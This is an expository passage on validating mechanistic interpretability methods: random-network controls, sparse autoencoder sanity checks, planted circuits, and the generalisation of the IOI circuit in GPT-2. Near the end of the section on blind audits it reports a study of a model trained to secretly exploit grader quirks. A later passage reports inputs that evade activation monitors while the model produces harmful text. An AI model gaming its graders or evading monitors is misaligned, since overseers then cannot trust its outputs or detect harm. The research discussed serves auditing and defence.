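Removing parts is a good test only if the rest of the network behaves as before. Suppose a main unit copies an input *x*, which is 0 or 1, and a backup unit computes ReLU(*x* − main). The output is the sum of the two. When *x* = 1, the main unit is 1, the backup is 0 and the output is 1. If we set the main unit to 0, the backup rises to 1 and the output stays at 1. Removing only the backup also leaves the output at 1. The output falls to 0 only if we remove both.

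Someone who tested these units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. An interchange would also be misleading. If we take the main unit's value from a run with *x* = 0 and insert it into a run with *x* = 1, the algorithm "copy *x*" predicts an output of 0. But the backup keeps the output at 1, so the correct explanation of the ordinary run fails the test.

Makelov and colleagues cite *The Hydra Effect*, which found that later components of a language model can compensate when researchers remove an earlier one, so patching a whole component may miss its contribution. GPT-2 Small also has "backup name movers", which behave somewhat like the name movers in the mango task.

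We can separate the two roles in our example by holding the backup at its ordinary value of 0 while removing the main unit. The output then falls to 0, which shows that the main unit was producing it. Letting the backup respond instead shows what the network would do after damage. Both results are correct, so an explanation should specify whether it describes the network's ordinary operation or its response to damage. In a large model, researchers may not know which of thousands of components to hold fixed.

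Redundancy probably also explains some of the 85 perfect circuits. If two parts of a network can each compute XOR, deleting either one leaves a working circuit. The two explanations conflict only if someone claims that one part is *the* mechanism, rather than that it is able to compute XOR.

### When two explanations are the same

To count rival explanations, we need a rule for when two of them are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two explanations are equivalent if they fit exactly the same networks.

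This gives sensible answers for XOR. "At least one, and not both" is equivalent to "not (both or neither)", because reversing labels always turns one into the other. The not-both and one-alone algorithms aren't equivalent, since only the first fits the sum network. At the one-half cut-off, every network that counts its inputs also fits the not-both algorithm, if we read any positive count as "OR is true". But a network whose OR unit never rises above 1 fits not-both without counting. Counting is therefore a more detailed description that includes not-both, so the two candidates that survived our interchanges don't conflict.

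The rule depends on which maps we allow. With the unrestricted maps of Sutter and colleagues, every algorithm for a task would fit every network covered by their theorem, so the rule would treat all those algorithms as equivalent.

Nobody can check every possible network, so the paper offers Congruity, a test for comparing two models without first working out what either one does. Researchers make variants of each model by altering components that don't contribute to the behaviour, which should leave the explanation unchanged. They then check how often a model's activations are closer to its own variant's than to the other model's. The score is near 1 if the variant is closer only about half the time, which suggests that the models share an explanation, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

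The test did well where the right answer was known. The researchers wrote six algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and built 100 transformers for each. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers first, and the other two count them. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting model and a counting model scored 0.01. The researchers also compared Pythia and GPT-2 models on sentences like the one about the mango. Average scores were 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them, which is consistent with other researchers' earlier finding that the two families use different circuits.

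Researchers can't yet use congruity to settle a dispute like the one over the GPT-2 direction. It compares two models, not two explanations of the same model. To make the variants, researchers must already know which components don't matter, and redundancy makes that hard to establish. The comparison of activations also allows only linear transformations, so it relies on the assumption about linearity that Sutter and colleagues could not justify.

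## Would the method report a mechanism where none exists?

Sutter and colleagues matched a sentence-completion algorithm to untrained language models that couldn't complete the sentences. If a method can match an algorithm to a model that can't do the task, a match with a trained model is little evidence that the trained model uses that algorithm.

A positive result is good evidence of a mechanism only if the method would probably have given a negative result had the mechanism been absent. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a network contains a certain mechanism, and our method reports the mechanism in 90% of the networks that have it. If the method also reports it in 80% of the networks that lack it, a positive result raises the probability only from 50% to 53%. If the method makes that mistake in only 5% of them, the probability rises to 95%.

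Researchers can estimate a method's false positive rate by testing it on negative controls, where they know the mechanism is absent, and its false negative rate by testing it on positive controls, where they know it is present.

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

The dead salmon in the title of Méloux and colleagues' paper comes from a 2009 study in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. Parts of its brain seemed to respond because a scanner takes measurements at thousands of points, and noise alone will make a few of them look active. With 10,000 points and a threshold that noise passes once in 1,000 tries, we would expect about ten false alarms. A stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests removes nearly all of them.

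Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers run a full analysis on a system they know has no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. They made one by giving the language model BERT random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and found the main directions along which these averages varied in each layer. Several directions correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold, which chance alone passes one time in twenty. They deliberately tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests, as the researchers who scanned the salmon had done, and don't expect the correlations to survive a correction.

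A probe trained on the random activations also predicted the sentiment of sentences it hadn't seen better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss as noise. A BERT with random weights still gives every word its own fixed list of numbers, so "dreadful" and "delightful" start out different, and the average over a sentence keeps some information about which words it contained. The probe can learn from that information even though the network has learned nothing about films or sentiment.

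Researchers knew of similar failures before anyone made the comparison with the salmon. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and found that some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image still produced plausible pictures.

### Testing against randomised control networks

A randomised control network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights, and researchers analyse it by the same method. Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. They score the explanation of the trained network, repeat the whole analysis on *B* control networks, and calculate

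*p* = (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

If the trained network beats all 100 controls, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty controls are enough to get *p* just below 0.05.

They applied the test to three kinds of probe. On the film reviews, now with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the controls. At the usual 5% threshold, that means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. The trained network's lead over the controls was larger in the later layers, so a larger experiment might have found a significant difference. The result therefore doesn't show that training taught BERT nothing about sentiment.

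For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the probes also looked impressive against a baseline that always gives the most common answer. But only BERT's middle layers remained significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin.

The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Other researchers had taken success at this task as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. The controls kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words on entry, but had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and the probe could still predict 38% after they had passed through all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the end of the network, the difference was about 25 times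 the typical variation among controls, while the equivalent figure for the embeddings compared with guessing was about 100. A ratio of 25 is strong evidence that the trained layers added something, but it doesn't mean that they added much, because the controls varied very little.

Controls test different things depending on what they randomise. Randomising all the weights except the embeddings shows what the later layers contributed, while randomising all the weights shows what training contributed as a whole. Shuffling the labels shows whether the probe could have found a pattern in noise. Rotating the activations at random is a good control for a claim about individual units, but a poor one for a linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated directions.

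Beating the controls shows that the result depends on something the network learned, but it doesn't confirm an explanation, because two rival accounts of what the network learned could both pass. The idle AND unit in the enlarged difference network would detect AND better than nearly any random unit, yet it has no effect on the output.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

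- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with random weights of the same average and spread as the trained ones, either with or without its trained embeddings;
- the model as it stood before training began;
- the trained model with noise for input, so that a word had different numbers each time it appeared.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually use a language model to label them. The model writes a description of each feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly. To score a description, Heap and colleagues gave it to a language model along with passages in which some words were marked, and prompted the model to judge whether the marked words were the ones that had activated the feature. They did this for 100 features from each autoencoder.

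In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version given noise as input scored close to chance. The randomised versions scored relatively badly in the smallest model, but their gap with the trained version narrowed as the models grew. The randomised versions were also closer to the trained version than to the noise version on measures of how well the autoencoders reproduced the activations. Repeating some of the experiments with ten times as much text made little difference.

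The features themselves differed between the trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues measured how many words each feature responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they stood for something more abstract. In the randomised models, features mostly responded to only one or a few words, even in later layers. One responded to "small" and another to "tasks". Such features are easy to describe, which is probably why they score well. The trained model also had features that responded to many words and still fitted their descriptions, which the randomised ones seemed to lack.

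An average score hides this difference, so a high one doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned to compute. It may not even show that the autoencoder is accurate. In one test, very small autoencoders reproduced a Pythia model's activations much less accurately than standard ones did, but their labels scored about the same.

Randomised models don't always come so close to trained ones. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered meaningful structure much better from models trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues, who cite this result, suggest that the difference lies in the data. A particular concept in language, such as "serendipitous", appears rarely, which suits a method that uses only a few features at a time, but a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare.

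### Labels that depend on where you look

Some labels are wrong even though the examples behind them are real. One feature from a randomised Pythia model responded most strongly to "Stark" in the names of a town (Starkville), a lighting company (Stark Raving Solutions) and a comic-book character (Tony Stark). The labelling model described it as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Someone who read only the label might think the random network had a concept of authority.

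Researchers made such mistakes before they used language models for the labelling. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a unit in BERT's last layer. The sentences that activated it most in a large dataset shared an obvious pattern, which made the unit seem easy to interpret. But the sentences that activated it most in another dataset had a different pattern. The same thing happened with directions spread over many units.

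The sum network from the XOR example can produce this illusion. Its first middle unit computes ReLU(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0 throughout a dataset, the unit is active exactly when *b* is 1, so anyone studying that dataset would call it a *b* detector. In a dataset where *b* is always 0, it looks like an *a* detector. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion in BERT partly to the geometry of its activations and partly to the narrow range of possible English sentences that any collection of text covers. They recommended using several datasets, which would show that the unit is not just a *b* detector as long as *a* varied in at least one of them.

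The size of an autoencoder also affects which features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether autoencoders could provide a complete list of a model's basic features, none of which could be split further. When they moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, some of the features added information, so the smaller lists were incomplete. They also trained an autoencoder on another autoencoder's feature directions and found that many features of larger autoencoders were combinations of features from a smaller one. For example, a feature for Einstein could be split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

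This failure differs from the one with the random BERT because both autoencoders may be describing something in the network, just as "Einstein" and "German scientist" can both describe the same man. But we can't call either list *the* features. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should either look for other ways to find basic units or choose whatever autoencoder size suits their task, which is close to the pragmatist position.

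### What random networks inherit from their inputs

It may be unfair to call these results false discoveries. A random network's input has structure, and some of that structure survives in the network. Méloux and colleagues accept this for parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the embeddings, and a probe that finds it in a random layer is correctly detecting information the layer contains.

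Heap and colleagues give a mathematical version of the defence. Suppose a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each its own direction and using only a few at a time, an arrangement called superposition. An activation might be 3 times the "small" direction plus 2 times the "dog" direction. Multiplying by any matrix *W*, including a random one, gives

*W*(3**s** + 2**d**) = 3(*W***s**) + 2(*W***d**)

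The directions have changed, but the same two features are active in the same amounts. An autoencoder trained on the result could still find a "small" feature and a "dog" feature.

Real layers also contain non-linear steps such as ReLU, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks that included such a step. The superposition in the data seemed to survive. But when they fed in noise with no features, the outputs also looked sparse, and an autoencoder could compress them almost as well. So some of the apparent structure may come from the random network itself. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributes in a transformer.

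The noise version of Pythia suggests that inheritance explains much of it. That version's labels were close to useless even though it has all the trained weights, whereas the fully randomised version's labels scored well with only a consistent list of random numbers for each word.

The defence supports the claim that a feature is present in the activations, but not that the network learned the feature or uses it to produce its behaviour. A mechanistic explanation must show at least that the network uses the feature. A random language model can't predict text, so none of its features can be part of a mechanism for predicting text.

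### Randomising the autoencoder

Researchers can also leave the network alone and randomise the tool. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature responds to an activation, and a decoder, which holds one direction for each feature and adds them up in those amounts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with one of these parts frozen at random values. In a milder version, they let each decoder direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. (The cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

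The table shows some of the results for Gemma. Explained variance is 1 if the autoencoder reproduces the activations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always outputting their average. The editing score measures how well researchers can use the features to change one fact, such as the country the model assigns to Paris, without disturbing others, such as the language people speak there. The two columns come from different autoencoder designs.

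| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random ones | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Only the mild version of the baselines matches fully trained autoencoders on these measures, although Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" them. The mild version still leaves features plenty of room to learn. If **u** is a feature's random starting direction and **t** is any direction perpendicular to it, then 0.8**u** + 0.6**t** is within the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to **t**. Two random directions in a model with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0, so 0.6 is well above chance.

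The labels need similar care. In the mild version, language models using the labels predicted with 88% accuracy which passages would activate a feature, compared with 90% for full training. But whether a passage activates a feature depends on the encoder, which the mild version trains freely. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 70%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So this test can tell learned responses from random ones, at least to some extent.

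The most worrying result comes from a test that looks for the single feature that best identifies a concept, such as a positive review. Accuracy was 70% with full training and 65% with a frozen random encoder. The autoencoders for Gemma have 73,728 features, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of so many will match a concept by chance. This is the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study, and reporting only the best feature makes it worse.

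They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. That seems right, because a high score is hard to interpret without a comparison to the frozen versions, and a new design that clearly beat them would have some evidence in its favour.

### Finding features that someone put there

Negative controls show how often a method reports something that isn't there, but a method that never reported anything would pass them all. To test whether autoencoders find features that do exist, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them. They then trained four popular autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of features in total and the correct number to use at a time.

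When all the directions were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true of real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance.

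TopK recovered nearly everything in the easier test, so the data must have contained enough information to identify the features, and the other designs must have failed for some other reason. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features left it fewer alternative ways to describe the data.

Heap and colleagues had more success with an easier problem, using 512 directions in 256 dimensions, or two per dimension instead of 32. A simple autoencoder recovered the directions almost perfectly as long as the penalty for using many features was neither too weak nor too strong. With a real model, nobody knows how many features there are or whether they form a list at all, so researchers can't choose the penalty by comparing the results with the true features. Both experiments assume that a network's activations are sums of a few fixed directions. If that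 is false, success on artificial data won't carry over to real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have since built SynthSAEBench (2026), a benchmark with more realistic artificial data.

### Networks with known circuits

Researchers need whole networks with known mechanisms to test methods that look for circuits. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. Because the program determines every weight, we know which part of the network carries out each step. But these networks are unusually tidy, and a method might succeed on them only for that reason.

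InterpBench (2024), by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, provides more realistic networks. Gupta and colleagues train each transformer so that interchange interventions on its parts have the effects expected from a chosen algorithm, and so that parts outside the intended circuit don't influence the output. Other researchers can then check whether a circuit-finding method returns the right parts. The 600 transformers used to test congruity served the same purpose, since their builders knew which of six algorithms each one used.

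Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed statistical tests for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). The tests check whether a circuit preserves the behaviour on its own, whether the behaviour disappears without it, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. They also compare a proposed circuit with random ones from the same network, which provides a negative control without a second network. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits that other researchers had described. Circuits deliberately built into a network did well, while those found in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

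The built-in circuits did well on the tests, so flaws in the tests are less likely to explain the mixed results for the circuits from trained transformers. Those circuits may be partly wrong, or the networks may not divide neatly into a circuit and everything else. For example, backup components would keep a behaviour going after researchers removed a correctly identified circuit.

### Blind audits

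In these examples, the people running the test often know the answer and can adjust their method until it gives that answer. A blind audit prevents this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with the hidden objective of getting high scores from the systems that grade answers during training, including by exploiting their supposed quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

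Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to draw the objective out in conversation. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. This is good evidence that more access helps, but it doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed, because the teams that had the weights also had the data. To find out, we would need teams with the weights but not the data. We would also want to include some models with no hidden objective, because otherwise an auditor who reports one in every model would get a perfect score.

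### From planted mechanisms to natural ones

If a method fails to find a planted mechanism, we have a strong reason to distrust it on similar mechanisms that arose in training, which are usually harder to find. Success is less informative, because it shows only that the method can find a planted mechanism of that kind in that kind of network.

Planting a mechanism may make it easier to find. A Tracr network gives each variable its own place, whereas a trained network may spread a variable over many units that also do other things. InterpBench's training suppresses influences from outside the circuit, which removes the backup routes that complicate ablations in ordinary models. An objective that researchers add in a short period of extra training may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually. In each case, the inference from planted to natural mechanisms is an induction that depends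 on the kind of local factual assumption Norton describes, namely that the natural mechanism resembles the planted one in whatever respects affect the method.

Researchers can partly test that assumption by planting the same mechanism in several ways. If a method finds the mechanism when it is compact but misses it when it is spread out or has a backup, the method may also miss natural mechanisms with those features. Researchers can also use mechanisms that nobody planted but that someone has since worked out in detail. The best candidate is the addition network, which learned its Fourier algorithm without anyone intending it to. A method that recovered the waves in that algorithm without researchers specifying them in advance would have passed a more realistic test than any compiled network can provide. However, researchers still understand very few networks well enough to use them this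 way.

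## Does an explanation hold for untested inputs and other networks?

Suppose an explanation correctly predicts a network's output on 1,000 prompts drawn independently from some source. If the explanation fails on a share *p* of all prompts from that source, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.003. A failure rate above 0.3% would therefore produce no failures less than 5% of the time, and statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound. At that rate, the explanation would still fail on 3,000 prompts a day in a service that handles a million a day. Testing 10,000 prompts without a failure lowers the bound to 0.03%.

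The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible prompts. This matters because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) allows 50,000<sup>15</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup>, sequences of 15 tokens, and we can test only a tiny fraction of them. But the bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the tested ones. If we drew test prompts uniformly at random from all those sequences, nearly all would be gibberish, and we would learn almost nothing about whether the explanation holds for English, even if we found no failures.

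### When the sample no longer applies

Some kinds of prompts are more common among a model's users than in the data researchers test. Suppose an explanation always fails on prompts that mix two languages, and one in 10,000 prompts in the researchers' source does this. A random sample of 1,000 prompts from that source has about a 90% chance of containing none. Even if the researchers find no failures in their sample, the explanation will fail on at least 10% of users' prompts if one in ten of those mixes languages.

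If no kind of prompt is more than *k* times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in testing. With *k* = 10, a bound of 0.3% in testing becomes 3% in use. No such bound holds if users send a kind of prompt that the test source never contains.

Sampling also offers little protection against people who look for failures. Someone trying to jailbreak a model can keep searching until a prompt works, so even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. Researchers can bias their own tests in favor of an explanation by adjusting it until it fits the test prompts, or by leaving out prompts the model got wrong. Further training changes the weights, so the 1,000 results then come from an earlier network. Only new tests or knowledge of what the training changed can show whether those results still apply.

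Hume's circularity argument applies to the assumption that future prompts will be like past ones, even if nothing seems to have changed. But researchers can at least say what would have to stay the same for an explanation to hold. Joshi and colleagues recommend borrowing from causal inference the idea of transportability, which concerns the conditions under which a result from one setting holds in another. To state those conditions for a network, researchers need to know which differences between prompts affect the mechanism. This can be hard to find out, as work on one much-studied circuit shows.

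### A circuit for choosing between two names

The sentence about Juana, Kristi and the mango belongs to a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In a typical example, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed that GPT-2 Small finds the names, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains.

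They attributed this algorithm to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce the attention that name mover heads give to "John", so the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. The circuit also includes heads that lower the right answer's score and backups that take over if the name movers fail.

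Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The strength of this preference, measured by the logit difference (the right name's score minus the wrong name's), averaged 3.56. To test the circuit alone, they replaced the outputs of all heads outside it with averages over sentences that contained three different names. These averages preserve the information that a name should come next, but not which one. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 lower than the whole model's, or 87% of it.

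The researchers who introduced the circuit also removed the same heads from it and from the whole model, to see whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and the model did behave alike when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type. But the circuit failed the hardest test, in which the researchers searched for the most damaging sets and found a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the model's original preference.

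### How the score depends on the test

The 87% figure also depends on how it is calculated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. Replacing the other heads' outputs with values from a single sentence instead of an average lowered the score. Removing connections between components instead of whole components raised it, and the median went well above 100% when they also used the word positions specified by the circuit. Averaging over more sentences raised the score too. The score was consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("John and Mary... John") than when it came second ("Mary and John... John").

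The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. If we first calculate a percentage for each prompt, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The real circuit's scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. That can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero, because the calculation divides by it.

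None of these changes alters GPT-2, so the different scores can't show that its mechanism has changed. Some of the changes test different things. Setting the other components to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test must include whatever supplies it. Setting them to their averages keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues found the same thing in a small Tracr network, whose mechanism is known. One connection carried only the positions of the letters. The network needed it, but a circuit could omit it and still pass tests that replaced its values with those from another input, because the positions were the same there. Three automatic methods had seemed to misidentify the circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of replacement to define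 the correct circuit.

### Repeating the other name

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) changed the sentences instead. In one version, they inserted "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John's gift. Both names then appear twice, so the three-step algorithm has no name left to output. In another, Mary's name appears three times. The table shows the average logit differences.

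| Appearances of the right name | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. In the original sentences, only "John" is repeated, so the circuit detects repetition only at the second "John". The test removes the corresponding information at all other words, so the circuit can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too, and it always suppresses "John". In the whole model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

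The high score is therefore an artefact of the test. The three-step algorithm also failed, because it can't explain why the model still usually prefers the right name. But the heads generalised well. When Nainani and colleagues looked for new circuits for these sentences, they found all the original heads again, plus some connections from the extra words.

### Explaining the mistakes

A more serious gap appears even on the original kind of sentence. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits also reproduce a model's mistakes. GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. With the other heads' outputs replaced by averages, Wang and colleagues' circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit agreed with the model on nearly 99% of prompts overall, but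 a rule that always gave the right name would agree slightly more often and explain none of the mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap arises because models are nearly undecided when they make mistakes, so that any small disturbance can change the answer. They compared right and wrong answers on which the model had been equally decided. The gap remained for every IOI circuit they reported, although it shrank for some circuits on science questions. The kind of replacement also matters here. With values from single sentences, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the mistakes and 91.2% of the right answers. A circuit for completing Python documentation didn't have the problem, and reproduced the model's mistakes slightly more often than its right answers.

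They then searched for heads to add to the IOI circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes, compared with 14.2% for the original, while its agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Circuits with random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes. Some of the added heads carry information about the object that John gives away. For the 137 mistakes that only the enlarged circuit reproduced, the researchers replaced this information with what the heads would have carried if the object had been a snack. This restored the right name in 107 cases.

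This evidence counts against the explanation as well as its score. The original heads seem to work as described, since they produced most of these mistakes when given the altered signals. But other parts of the network influence them, and the three-step algorithm leaves out the object.

The mechanism may also vary between prompts that the model answers correctly. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each such prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups by name order, and the same name mover received different signals in each group. When the correct name came second in the opening pair, several heads marked it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the signals seemed to reflect more general patterns of repetition.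 Franco and colleagues call these descriptions suggestive, because a language model also judged their accuracy. But the grouping doesn't depend on the descriptions, and it suggests that the effect of name order on Miller and colleagues' scores may be partly real.

The claim that "the name movers copy the right name" holds for more sentences than any detailed account of how they find that name. It also predicts less, since we can't use it to work out when they will copy the wrong name.

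### From one network to another

The clearest evidence that mechanisms vary between networks comes from modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some networks add angles, like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, while others represent the two numbers as points on a circle and take the point halfway between them. The direction of the halfway point depends on the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the numbers are. If the numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, the halfway point is the centre, which has no direction, so the network has to rely on circles with other frequencies. Its confidence therefore varies between pairs with the same sum, which lets researchers tell the two methods apart. Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could change which method it learned, and some networks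 used more than one.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that these methods are versions of a single, more abstract one, in which a network combines several imprecise clues to the answer. Both papers can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. Predicting which pairs of numbers will produce a network's least confident outputs requires the more detailed description.

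*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* cites earlier findings that the language models GPT-2 Small and Medium use the same IOI circuit, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. If Pythia models also share an explanation, as the congruity test indicates, researchers could study the version with 160 million weights and apply the result to the one with 2.8 billion. They would still have to be careful about details, because the larger models' circuits have more components, and Franco and colleagues found that the circuits in the small Pythia model depended more on the wording of the sentence than on the order of the names.

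*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) offers evidence for greater similarity. It looks for a "core", a small set of directions on which the task depends, in six models from the GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families. The tests used new sentences and names. Removing the core left the models' scores barely able to distinguish prompts where one name was right from prompts where the other was. Removing a random set of directions had no effect. This shows that each model relies on a small set of directions that generalises to new sentences. It doesn't show that the models compute the answer by the same steps, since removing the core would do as much damage if the steps differed.

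### One computation, many mechanisms

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be a particular state of the human brain, because an octopus could presumably feel pain with a very different brain. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. Jaegwon Kim later argued that it limits what we can generalise from samples. "Jade" is the name of two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so if all our samples are jadeite, we have little reason to expect what we learn from them to hold for jade in general. Similarly, networks that can add may do so by different mechanisms, in which case finding a mechanism in some of them would give us little reason to expect it in the others.

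A single network can also produce the same behaviour in more than one way. Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 has backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. But *The Hydra Effect* reports that a model trained without dropout also compensated for missing layers, typically restoring about 70% of the lost effect. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Luke Bailey and colleagues designed inputs that made a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless to monitoring tools. They retrained a monitor to catch these inputs more than 70 times, and each time they could find new ones that evaded it. Ordinary prompts may never produce such activations, but an explanation of how the model usually represents harmful requests won't cover inputs designed to avoid that representation.

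Multiple realisation means that a result from one network needs further support before we apply it to others, though it doesn't show that a particular network has no discoverable mechanism. One source of support would be a theory of which mechanisms training tends to produce. In John Norton's example, a chemist can measure the melting point of one pure sample of bismuth and apply the result to all bismuth, because chemistry gives her good reason to expect samples of an element to have the same melting point.

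Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is beginning to emerge. They point out that researchers know the equations that govern training and can measure every weight and activation throughout, so the difficulty comes from complexity, not hidden causes. Their evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly and patterns that recur across networks and tasks. They compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two to help each other.

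This reply is promising, but it doesn't yet justify applying an explanation of one language model to another. Simon and colleagues say that the theory mainly describes coarse averages, such as how error falls as networks grow. A theory could predict average error accurately without predicting whether a network will add angles or find the halfway point. A theory that could predict which method a network learns from its training settings would help with induction across networks, and Zhong and colleagues' networks would be a good test.

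### What a mechanism adds to past behaviour

GPT-2 chose the wrong name in about 0.7% of the original IOI sentences, and that record alone would suggest a similar error rate on more sentences of that kind. Wang and colleagues believed that the model relied on detecting repeated names, so they expected it to have trouble if both names were repeated. The error rate rose to 23.4% when they added a sentence that repeated the right name as well, but was 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead. If longer passages were simply harder, both additions should have caused more mistakes.

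Wang and colleagues admit that people could have found these examples without the circuit. They also couldn't tell from the circuit how much worse the model would do, so they had to run it. A fresh sample of such sentences gives a new estimate and a new bound. Knowing the mechanism helps here mainly by suggesting which kinds of input to sample separately. It can also suggest which differences are unlikely to matter. For example, Wang and colleagues simulated what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a name, and that name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time. This gives some reason to expect the circuit to work with untested names.

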